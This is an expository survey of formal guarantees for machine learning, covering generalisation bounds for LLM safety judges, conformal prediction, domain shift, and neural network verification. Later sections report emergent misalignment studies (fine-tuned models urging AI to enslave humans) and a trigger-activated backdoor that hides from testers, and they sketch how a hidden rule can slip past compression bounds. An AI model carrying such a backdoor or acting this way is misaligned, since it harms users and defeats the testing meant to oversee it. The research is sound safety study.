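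The models with the smallest descriptions so far are those that judge other models' answers. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, adapted five such judges, which label a reply as safe or unsafe. In the most extreme case, they changed an eight-billion-parameter judge using one two-bit number for each of its 32 layers and one shared 16-bit scale, a total of 80 bits plus a little overhead. The table gives results for the largest Qwen3Guard judge, with 95% confidence.

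| Data set | Training examples | Test error, small adaptation | Proved limit | Test error, ordinary adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 15.8% | 36.0% | 9.7% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 14.3% | 26.5% | 10.7% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 15.1% | 17.8% | 11.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.2% | 16.9% | 14.1% |

The proved limit on the error for BeaverTails is less than a percentage point above the measured error, which is very tight for a network of this size. But the ordinary adaptations make fewer mistakes on every data set, and the proved limit for each of them is 100%, so a company that wanted a useful guarantee would have to accept a less accurate judge.

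A company that can't change a model's weights may still be able to choose its prompt. A language model gives every sentence a probability, which can serve as the prior, so a natural-sounding prompt takes few bits to encode. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) searched for prompts that would make Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash detect hate speech, using at most 160 examples per prompt. They selected "Is this hate speech?", which takes about 25 bits. Its measured error on new examples was 11.2%, and the proved limit, at 90% confidence, was 46.8%, only just better than tossing a coin for a yes-or-no question. A longer prompt, chosen for accuracy alone, did better in training but slightly worse on new examples (14.1%), and its limit was 163%. The theory would predict this result, though one small data set is weak evidence.

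All three results require that the original model did not learn from the examples used in the bound. If it did, the prior depends on those examples and the proof fails. Outsiders often can't check this, because they don't know what a model trained on. Lamb and colleagues say only that they are not aware of any overlap between their judges' training data and the examples.

### A guarantee for the original network

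Bazinet and colleagues avoid altering the network at all. They train a second, simpler model, called a surrogate, that has a good bound of its own, and then measure how often the two models disagree on fresh data. Whenever the original network is wrong, either the surrogate is wrong as well or the two disagree. Therefore

error of original ≤ error of surrogate + rate of disagreement

Measuring disagreement between models requires no labels, because it doesn't depend on which model is right. A standard sampling bound then applies to the difference between the measured and true rates of disagreement.

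On MNIST, their network had a test error of 0.5%, and the best limit was 1.8%, with 99% confidence. On CIFAR-10, ResNet18 had a test error of 5.8% and a limit of 17.4%. Two small language models, GPT-2 and DistilBERT, sorted Amazon reviews into positive and negative, with a loss that cannot exceed 0.18. DistilBERT's loss was 0.012 and its limit 0.059. GPT-2's loss was 0.010, but its limit was 0.152 because its surrogate was much worse. These models are all small by current standards. A frontier model would need a surrogate simple enough to certify and good enough to agree with it nearly all the time.

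### Why not simply test the model?

A strong objection to compression bounds is that an ordinary held-out test needs no compression. Zhu and colleagues, whose work is described above, also prove a theorem for a model evaluated on fresh problems with checkable answers. This theorem has no term for the model's length, so it applies to an ordinary held-out test. With 4,096 fresh problems and 64 attempts at each, the margin is 2.4 points, compared with 11 points for the compression bound on mathematics, which used more than a hundred times as many problems.

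The tightest bounds from Bazinet and colleagues also depend on testing, since they came from surrogates trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, they set aside about 9,000 images to measure disagreement. If they had used the labels of those images, a simple test would have bounded the error at roughly 7.5% instead of 17.4%. Their method is worth using when fresh examples are plentiful and labels are expensive.

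Defenders of these bounds reply that labelled data are sometimes scarce, and that every example held out for testing is one fewer for training. Lamb and colleagues found that with very little held-out data, their bounds were tighter than a test, by up to 27 points on Egida. But a test became tighter once they held out about 10% of the examples for the two smallest data sets, or 1% for Aegis. On BeaverTails the two methods stayed within three points of each other. The bounds therefore save a modest amount of labelled data, which matters least to the developers of the largest models because they can easily obtain a test set.

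A related reply is that a test set becomes less reliable with reuse. If a team tests many models and keeps the best, that model may have scored well by chance, whereas the compression bound covers every model at once. But a team that fixes 1,000 candidates in advance and tests them all on 10,000 examples can correct for this by widening the margin of error from 1.4 points to 2.3. The problem is more serious when each test result influences the next model, though the team can then collect a new test set.

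The better reply is that a test measures whether a model generalises but doesn't explain why. The compression bound suggests that a model generalises because training found a short description that fits the data, and some predictions of this explanation look right. Qiu and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer bits to reach the same loss. With the amount of data fixed, both the bound and the actual test loss improved as model size increased. When they trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the penalty for description length soon grew faster than training loss fell, as one would expect if the model had started to memorise the data.

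This explanation is incomplete, because the models that perform best have no useful bound. The ordinary adaptations in the table generalise better than the tiny ones, and so do the large adaptations that Zhu and colleagues used as teachers. These better adaptations may have short descriptions that nobody has found, or they may generalise for some other reason. A vacuous bound is not evidence that a model is bad, so a developer who chose models by their bounds would reject many of the best models.

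### What a low error would leave open

These bounds rest on the same assumption φ as an ordinary test, that new data come from the same distribution as the examples. For Lamb and colleagues, φ also requires that the model being judged, its settings and the mix of requests stay the same. A change in any of these means recalculating the bound on new labelled examples. The examples need not be easy. The bound holds for Egida, a collection of attempts to trick models into unsafe answers, but only for attempts drawn from that same collection.

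Even if φ holds, a limit on average error falls far short of guaranteeing safe behaviour. A language model with a low next-token loss is good at predicting text, including text in which people lie or explain how to make weapons. A limit on a mathematics model's error rate covers only the errors that the checking program can detect. Likewise, code that passes its unit tests by cheating counts as correct. The limits for the judges are the most relevant to safety, since the judges' task is to recognise harmful answers. But if only 5% of replies are harmful, a judge that called every reply safe would have an error rate of 5%, which is lower than any limit in the table.

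A short description also doesn't protect against deliberate tampering. Someone could add a hidden rule to the image network compressed to 400,000 bits, so that it gives a chosen wrong answer whenever a certain mark appears in the picture. If the rule takes 1,000 bits, the term added to training error rises by less than 0.05 percentage points. If the mark never appears in the training pictures, training error doesn't change. The bound still holds because pictures with the mark are rare in the distribution it describes, but anyone who knows about the mark can make the network fail every time.

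## Whether guarantees survive when the world differs from the data

The bounds on language models and judges all assume that new data come from the same distribution as the examples. *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* called for theory and experiments on cases where a learned concept is applied in a context unlike any in its training. Statisticians can now correct for some differences between old and new data, if they know enough about those differences. The failures that the 2015 article was concerned with have appeared in experiments, and no existing guarantee would have predicted them.

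### A set of answers instead of one

Conformal prediction turns a model's single answer into a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, called the coverage. It assumes less about the data than most statistical methods and nothing about the model. Suppose a language model answers multiple-choice questions by giving each of six options a probability, and a company wants 90% coverage. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, works like this:

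1. Collect 99 questions with known answers that the model did not train on. These are the calibration questions.
2. Give each one a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option. A high score means that the model thought the correct answer unlikely.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Say it is 0.85.
4. For a new question, return every option whose score would be at most 0.85, which means every option with a probability of at least 15%.

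This works because, if the order of the hundred questions carries no information, the new question's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the scores (ignoring ties). It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it is no higher than the threshold and the set contains the correct answer. For n calibration examples and an allowed miss rate of α, the threshold is the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up. With only eight examples and a 90% target, the threshold would be the ninth smallest of eight scores, which doesn't exist, so the method has to return every option.

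The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the hundred questions was equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled pack, although the cards are not independent. The guarantee still holds for a poor model, but the sets are larger. A model that guesses will usually return nearly all six options, which satisfies the guarantee but isn't useful.

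*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos et al., 2024) extends conformal prediction to errors that come in degrees, such as the share of tumours that a scan-reading program misses. The user needs a setting that makes the program more cautious and a loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as caution increases. With 99 calibration scans and a target average loss of 10%, the method picks the least cautious setting at which the losses on those scans add up to at most 9. Even if the new scan has the maximum loss of 1, the losses then add up to at most 10 across 100 scans.

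### Coverage on average and coverage for you

The 90% is an average over all the questions that might arrive. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, with 95% coverage. If 4% of patients were under 25, the ranges could be wrong for all of them and still reach 95% coverage overall, as long as coverage for the other patients was 99%.

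A patient would prefer a range with 95% coverage for people exactly like them. Earlier work had shown that, without further assumptions, a method can guarantee this only if its ranges are infinitely long on average. When the measurements vary continuously, the data contain nobody exactly like the new patient, and the drug's effect could change suddenly at that exact combination of age, history and symptoms.

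Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker guarantee of 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude way to get this is to give everyone ranges with 99.5% coverage across all patients. Even if every miss fell in one such group, that group's miss rate would be at most 5%. But these ranges may be far too wide to help a doctor. Barber and colleagues' main theorem shows that no method can do essentially better if the guarantee has to hold for every possible group and every distribution.

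Guarantees are possible for a limited list of groups. For example, a hospital can calibrate separately for patients under 25 if it identified that group beforehand and has enough such patients in its data.

### Deleting claims until the rest are true

A chatbot's answer is a paragraph, and nobody can list all the paragraphs that might be correct. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) avoids the need for such a list by making the answer vaguer. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" allows more possible birthplaces than "Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm", so it works like a larger prediction set.

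The method splits an answer into separate claims and scores the model's confidence in each. For each calibration question, it finds the lowest confidence cut-off that leaves only true claims. The conformal rule then picks one cut-off for all future answers, and the system deletes every claim that scores below it. The theorem guarantees that all the remaining claims are correct with at least the chosen probability.

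With GPT-4, this raised the share of answers with no false claims from 30% to 80% for short biographies, from 78% to 93% for factual questions and from 75% to 95% for mathematics problems. Mohri and Hashimoto report that most of the original claims remained. "Correct" means judged correct by the person or system that checked the calibration answers, so the checker's mistakes carry over to the guarantee.

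In later experiments, less useful content remained after the deletions. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to smaller open models writing about eight kinds of subject, with a target of 80%. For Gemma-3 12B, the method removed about 81% of the correct claims. An answer with no claims left counts as a success because it contains no false ones. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that high targets often produced empty answers, even when the model had a reference text containing the information it needed.

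Coverage for individual subjects also varied widely around the average. With a single cut-off for all eight subjects, coverage on Gemma-3 ranged from 65.1% for artworks to 87.7% for films. A separate cut-off for each subject brought all eight within about a point of the target, but this requires knowing the subject of every question. Rubashevskii and colleagues therefore trained a small network to adjust the cut-off to the wording of the question, which narrowed the range to between 77.7% and 81.4%. The theorem still guarantees only average coverage, so the improvement for individual subjects is an empirical result.

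The test questions in that experiment came from the same mix as the calibration questions, so there was no shift. But coverage on artwork questions was only 65.1%, so if users began asking only about artworks, average coverage would fall to about 65%.

### Coverage after the data or the model changes

In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) produced shifts of this kind by calibrating on questions from one academic subject and testing on another. They tested 16 open models on all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects, with a 90% coverage target. Every model had pairs for which coverage fell well below 90%, and several models missed the target on more than half the pairs.

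The guarantee can also fail when the questions stay the same but the way the model is run changes. Companies often run a model at lower numerical precision to save memory, or change its temperature, a setting that controls how evenly it spreads probability over its options. Either change alters the scores. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested eight small models at three levels of precision and four temperatures. The table gives the models' average coverage at the lowest precision and temperature, with a target of 90%.

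| Benchmark | Calibrated with the same settings | Average over the other settings | Worst of the other settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting by topic) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

A company could therefore have a valid proof of 90% coverage, run its model with a different combination of precision and temperature, and get little more than 50% coverage on hard exam questions. The size of the drop varied so much between models and benchmarks that Doula and Mühlhäuser found no simple ordering of the settings that predicted it. They propose calibrating separately for each setting and using the highest threshold. This restored coverage in nearly all cases but made the sets larger, and it protects only against changes that someone has already listed.

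These models were small, and a more capable one would usually return smaller sets. But the proof assumes exchangeability regardless of how capable the model is.

### Reweighting the old data

If the mix of cases has changed in a known way, the method can count some calibration examples more than others. In an invented example, a camera system has 99 calibration photographs, 79 taken by day and 20 by night, drawn from a collection that is 80% daytime. In use, 80% of its photographs are taken at night. Night photographs are four times as common as before and day photographs a quarter as common, so each night photograph counts as 4 and each day photograph as 0.25.

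At most 10% of the total weight can lie above the threshold, and the calculation must include the new photograph as if it had the worst possible score. For a new night photograph, the total weight is 103.75, so about 10.4 can lie above the threshold. The new photograph takes up 4 of that, which leaves room for only one of the 20 calibration photographs taken at night. By a standard formula, the 99 weighted photographs are equivalent to about 31 unweighted ones.

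Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues proved in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) that this weighting restores the guarantee if the weights are correct and the relation between inputs and correct answers has not changed. As a kind of input becomes rarer in the calibration data, its weight grows, until the weight of the new example alone exceeds the allowed 10% and the method returns every possible answer. If that kind of input never appeared in the calibration data, as in a "radically new context", no finite weight is correct.

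Weights are also hard to estimate for text because prompts can differ in so many ways. Lin and colleagues convert each prompt into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, then train a classifier to tell old prompts from new ones and calculate weights from its outputs. They also limit the weight of the new prompt so that the sets don't include every option. The method raised the median coverage of all 16 models, with modestly larger sets.

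The theorem guarantees 90% minus a gap that depends on how differently the scores behave in the two settings. Calculating a score requires the correct answer, so nobody can measure the gap without labelled examples from the new setting. The method needs only unlabelled prompts, so someone can run it without being able to tell how far below 90% the guarantee falls.

### The term that nobody can check

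This difficulty is not peculiar to conformal prediction. Shai Ben-David and colleagues gave the standard analysis for classifiers with two possible labels in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). For any classifier h in a chosen class, they proved that

error in the new setting ≤ error in the old setting + D + λ

D measures how far apart the two sets of inputs are. Two classifiers in the class may disagree more often in one setting than in the other, and D is the largest such difference for any pair. The last term, λ, is the sum of the classifier h*'s errors in the two settings, where h* is the classifier for which that sum is smallest.

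The bound holds because h can be wrong in the new setting only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. Their rate of disagreement there is at most D higher than in the old setting, where they can disagree only if one of them is wrong. The error of h in the new setting is therefore at most its error in the old setting, plus D, plus the errors of h* in both settings.

Engineers can estimate the first term from the labels they already have, and D from unlabelled inputs, roughly by training a model to tell new inputs from old ones. But λ includes the error of h* in the new setting, which they can't measure without labels from that setting.

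Suppose a filter for abusive messages misclassifies 3% of messages on one forum, and its owners want to use it on another where people write almost the same messages, so that D is 1%. If a single filter could achieve 1% error on each forum, λ is 2% and the bound is 6%. But suppose the members of the second forum are old friends who use the same insults affectionately, and such insults make up 30% of the messages on both forums. Any filter will then misclassify them on one forum or the other, so λ is roughly 30% and the bound rises to roughly 34%, even though the unlabelled messages look the same in both cases.

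Once the owners have labelled a few hundred messages from the second forum, they could estimate λ, but they could instead measure the filter's error directly. The theorem is more useful for explaining what transfer between settings requires than for certifying it. The theorem also applies to the 2015 article's goal of learning a concept such as injury. Unlabelled descriptions of an unfamiliar plan may show that the plan is unusual, but not whether people would count its effects as injuries.

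### Estimating errors from disagreements

Jacob Steinhardt and 2015 grant winner Percy Liang show in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (2016) how to estimate error without labels. They assume that each input has three parts that are independent of one another once the correct label is fixed. They do not assume that the best predictor stays the same, which a small λ requires.

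A simplified version shows how accuracy on new inputs can be calculated without labelling any of them. Three classifiers each look at a different part of the input and answer yes or no. Each is equally reliable on both labels, and their errors are independent. Let cᵢ be twice the accuracy of classifier i, minus 1, so that guessing gives 0 and perfect accuracy gives 1. Twice the rate at which classifiers i and j agree, minus 1, then equals cᵢ × cⱼ. If classifiers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of new inputs, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, the products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. So c₁ is √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24), or 0.8, which means the first classifier is 90% accurate.

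The same agreement rates would arise if all three classifiers were worse than guessing, with the first one right only 10% of the time. Ruling that out requires other information, such as knowing that one of them is better than chance. The independence assumption is harder to defend. If the three classifiers have all learned the same misleading cue, they will make the same mistakes and agree on everything, and the formula will put their accuracy at 100%. Models trained on the same data are likely to share such cues, and the method can't detect this from their agreement.

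### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When they put it somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before.

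The same pattern appeared in a maze where the agent, a mouse, had to find a piece of cheese. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went to the upper right corner.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, and distinguish it from an ordinary loss of competence. An agent that falls into a pit in an unfamiliar level has failed to generalise its skill, whereas the CoinRun agent kept its skill but used it for the wrong purpose. The second kind of failure would be much more dangerous in a powerful system. The agent earned its reward only by touching the coin, so the reward was correct and a designer who checked the specification would have found no mistake.

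"Get the coin" and "go to the right" earn the same reward on every training level, so no number of successful trials on such levels could show which goal the agent had learned.

Ben-David's bound applies to a simplified version, in which a classifier judges whether a spot is the one to head for. Suppose the coin is away from the right-hand end in 95% of the new levels, and every test case is the right-hand end of a level. A classifier that detects coins and one that detects right-hand ends always agree in training but disagree on 95% of the new cases, so D is at least 95%. An engineer with pictures of the new levels would learn that the old guarantee no longer applies. But the bound is the same for the coin classifier, which makes no errors on the new cases, as for the right-hand-end classifier, which is wrong on 95% of them.

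The experiments suggest a remedy. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in some training levels, the agent ran past it less often, and it did so even less often as they increased the share of these levels. This works if designers know which two features their data fail to separate. In a video game, they can easily see that the coin never moves, but a large collection of text contains many such regularities that nobody has listed.

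### Insecure code and bad advice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a more surprising failure in language models in *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with security flaws without mentioning them. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, the researchers classed about 20% of its answers as misaligned. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to those questions.

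Models did not change in this way when they were trained on secure code, or when they were trained on the same insecure code but the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change. A plausible explanation is that the model learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give people bad code, and then behaved like that assistant elsewhere.

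Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues obtained stronger effects in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The effect appeared in models with only half a billion parameters, and a very small adaptation produced it in a larger model.

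That last result matters for the compression bounds, which are tightest when training changes a model only slightly. Such a bound might prove that the adapted model will keep giving the bad medical advice it learned to give, for new patients like those in its training data, but it would not cover the model's answer to a question about ruling the world. It also would not distinguish between Betley's two models trained on insecure code if both had fitted their examples equally well with adaptations of the same size, even though only one became broadly misaligned.

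The other guarantees don't help either. Conformal prediction needs calibration questions that are exchangeable with the new ones, and programming requests are not exchangeable with questions about politics. Reweighting can't help, because the training examples contain no political questions to count more heavily. Almost any classifier can distinguish the two kinds of question, so Ben-David's distance would be near its maximum and the bound would allow any error rate. This correctly signals that the guarantee no longer offers any assurance, but the bound would be just as loose for a model that had learned to write secure code and remained harmless.

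Researchers have learned more here from measurement than from theory. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found patterns of activity inside the affected models that correspond to undesirable characters. One of these, which they call a "toxic persona", predicted especially well whether a model would show the effect. They also found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the effect. These findings about particular models are useful but are not guarantees, though they may eventually suggest an assumption from which someone can prove a theorem.

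An ordinary test would also have caught the first case with little effort, as long as someone thought to ask a programming model about something other than programming. If a model gives misaligned answers 20% of the time, ten independent answers have an 89% chance of including at least one. But Betley and colleagues also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when a particular marker appeared in the prompt. It gave misaligned answers to about half of the selected questions with the marker, but less than 0.1% of the time without it. A tester who didn't know about the marker could easily have asked a thousand questions and found nothing wrong.

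## Whether a trained network can be proved correct on every input

Engineers can prove that some trained networks meet a requirement on every input in a stated region, which a bound on average error cannot guarantee. The proofs are most useful for networks with a few hundred neurons and requirements that can be written as inequalities. For image networks with millions of parameters, they mostly cover tiny changes to one picture at a time. They do not yet extend to language models that write text.

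### Small changes that reverse an answer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) explain in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an attacker can usually make a network mislabel a picture it had labeled correctly, using a change too small for people to see. Researchers have proposed many training methods to prevent this, but stronger attacks later defeated most of them.

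A low average error offers no protection against an attacker, who doesn't choose changes at random. Suppose a simple classifier adds up the 150,528 colour values in a picture, each with a weight of 1 or −1, and picks a label by whether the total is positive. If random noise moves every value up or down by one step, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically moves by √150,528, or about 388 steps. An attacker who knows the weights can make every change push the same way, which moves the total by 150,528 steps. Someone could test millions of noisy pictures without finding a change even a fiftieth as effective. A classifier with a proved error of at most 1% could therefore have an adversarial example right next to every picture it labels correctly.

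### Checking every case

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed how to prove that a network meets a requirement on every input in a region. The method applies to networks whose neurons are rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU takes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z), so it is either on and outputs z, or off and outputs 0.

Once we know which neurons are on, the network is just a linear function, and a standard technique called linear programming can tell whether any input breaks a linear requirement. But n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off. For 300 neurons, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to check separately. Reluplex avoids most of them:

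1. It searches for an input that would violate the requirement.
2. It treats the value entering each ReLU and the value leaving it as separate variables, and lets them disagree for a while.
3. It repairs one disagreement or broken limit at a time.
4. If the same ReLU has needed five repairs, it splits the search into one case with that neuron on and another with it off.
5. It stops when it finds a violating input, or when every case has led to a contradiction, which proves the requirement.

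Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons settled all the others.

They tried the method on ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of the collision-avoidance system that Platzer's tool helped to analyse. A prototype replaced a 2-gigabyte table of advice with 45 networks of 300 ReLUs each, which together needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Earlier certification methods included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice between the simulated cases.

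Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in two kinds of situation with another aircraft directly ahead. These 84 proofs took about 11 hours. Proving another requirement for 41 networks took four and a half days, and the attempts for the remaining four ran out of time. Reluplex also found an input for which one network's advice was inconsistent with the original table, a fault that the developers planned to correct by retraining.

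The verifier correctly found that 35 networks violated the requirement that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The networks sometimes broke this rule because they have a strong tendency to repeat their previous advice. After seeing the result, people reconsidered the requirement and decided that the networks were behaving acceptably.

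None of these proofs shows that aircraft following the advice will avoid each other. Katz and colleagues suggest combining the proofs with the earlier analysis of how the aircraft move.

### Why some networks will always be hard

Katz and colleagues also report a proof that this kind of verification is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that is fast in every case for any of the many NP-complete problems, and a fast method for one would give fast methods for all of them.

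Proving a network correct on every input can be hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and solving it means finding a choice of true and false that makes every clause true. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 means true. For the clause above, the neuron max(0, c − a − b) outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. To rule out inputs such as 0.5, the network also computes x − max(0, 2x − 1) for each variable x, which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The network outputs the sum of all these terms, which is 0 for some input exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore decide quickly whether any such puzzle has a solution, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

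This result concerns the worst case, and engineers rarely build networks that encode hard puzzles. ACAS Xu shows that verification can be manageable for useful networks, but there is no general guarantee that it will be for the next one.

### Limits that move through the layers

Most leading tools now calculate limits on what each layer can output, then split into cases only where those limits are too loose. A network with two neurons is enough to show how this works. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, and it computes

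h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose we want to prove that y is never more than 1.5. The simplest method is to calculate an interval of possible values at each step through the network. Since x lies between −1 and 1, so does −x, and both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1. Their sum is therefore between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove the requirement, because the calculation allows h₁ and h₂ to be 1 at the same time, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

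The CROWN family of methods keeps track of x by using straight lines as bounds instead of fixed numbers. For z between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2. So h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (−x + 1)/2. Adding these cancels x and gives y ≤ 1, which proves the requirement.

Splitting into cases also works here. If x is at least 0, then h₂ is 0, and if x is at most 0, then h₁ is 0. In both cases y lies between 0 and 1. This method is called branch-and-bound. In a deep network, the straight lines lose some accuracy at each layer, so a tool calculates limits for the whole region, then splits on an undecided neuron and calculates tighter limits for each half. It keeps splitting until it has proved the requirement or run out of time.

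The strongest tool of this kind, α,β-CROWN, adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten the limits and uses information from each split. In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues describe a recent addition that cuts away parts of a region to reduce the computation. They report that it more than halved the running time on one control problem.

### What the tools could verify in 2025

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports how seven tools did on 25 sets of questions. α,β-CROWN won and settled about 95% of the questions in the main track, although two-fifths of those questions concerned sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the sets.

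| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Violation found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| Power-grid planners | 4,000 to 680,000 | 58 | 5 | 6 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| CIFAR-100 image networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Tiny ImageNet image network | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 25 |
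| VGG16 image network | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |

Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions with a limit of 116 seconds per question, whereas some originally took days.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is about 1,800 times larger than the vision transformers, but α,β-CROWN settled every question about it, from changing one pixel to changing every pixel. A small enough change leaves most neurons on or off as they were, so the verifier has few cases to split. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, also contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than ReLUs. The ones in the competition had only two or three layers, and their designers had simplified them to make verification easier.

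These figures don't show how often ordinary networks are robust. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the questions about vision transformers, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and left out those that a basic version of the method could answer. For the vision transformers, the team also removed pictures on which a standard attack succeeded. These transformers labelled only about 60% of unaltered pictures correctly, so a proof that their answer stays the same is often of limited use.

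Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, scheduled the next round of results for Lisbon in July 2026.

### A vote among noisy copies

Randomised smoothing offers a guarantee for networks of any size because it uses only their outputs. Cohen and colleagues take any classifier f and build a new one, g, from it. To label a picture, g makes many copies of it, adds random noise to each, runs f on each one, and returns the most common label.

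A small change to the original picture can't greatly alter such a vote, because the noisy copies of the two pictures largely overlap. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. If f gives the top label with probability at least p_A, and every other label with probability at most p_B, then g's answer stays the same for every change smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For p_A = 0.99 it is 2.326, and for p_B = 0.01 it is −2.326. With noise of 0.5, R is therefore 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

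The proof is based on the classifier that an attacker could exploit most easily, given these probabilities. This classifier's boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the attacker's change. Moving the picture by a distance d lowers the probability of the top label to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). In the example, a move of 0.5 lowers it from 99% to about 91%, and a move of 1.16 lowers it to 50%, at which point the other label can win. No classifier with the same probabilities can do worse, so the formula needs no assumption about f.

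Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with every colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. A distance of 1.16 lets an attacker change 100 values by about 30 steps each, out of 255. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over all 150,528 values, each one changes by less than one step.

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so researchers estimate it from samples. If about 690 noisy copies all get the same label, we can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 99%. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies of each picture, which took 110 seconds per picture on ImageNet. Even if all 100,000 copies agreed, the certified radius at a noise level of 0.5 could not exceed about 1.9, however robust the classifier was.

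Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that g labels correctly and for which there is a proof that no change up to a given distance alters the label. On ImageNet in 2019, it was 49% at a distance of 0.5, 37% at 1 and 12% at 3. More noise certifies larger distances but makes pictures harder to recognise. The classifier that did best at 0.5 labelled 67% of unaltered pictures correctly, while the one that did best at 3 labelled 44%. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised the ImageNet figure at 0.5 to 71% in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), and reached about 65% on CIFAR-10 at the same distance. They used a second network to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it.

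### Whether the certified changes matter

Critics often object that real threats rarely resemble the changes these proofs cover. Kaulen and colleagues describe a set of questions about indoor robots in which the camera moves by around a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a fraction of a thousandth of a degree. A real robot's camera moves much further. An attacker might also put a sticker on a road sign, which changes a small part of the picture by far more than any of these proofs allow.

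A small change is even harder to define for text, because adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The competition's sentence classifiers show what is currently possible. One of them detects users who ask whether they are talking to a robot. Its designers took a sentence and produced variants with misspellings, different words and new phrasing. A language model turned each variant into a list of 30 numbers, and the designers drew the smallest box that contained all the lists. The verifier then had to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the correct label.

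α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these questions, but the requirement failed in 647. Neither result is easy to interpret. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers, so a new phrasing may fall outside the box. Many points inside the box probably correspond to no sentence at all, so a violation there may be harmless. None of the competition's 25 sets of questions included a language model that writes text.

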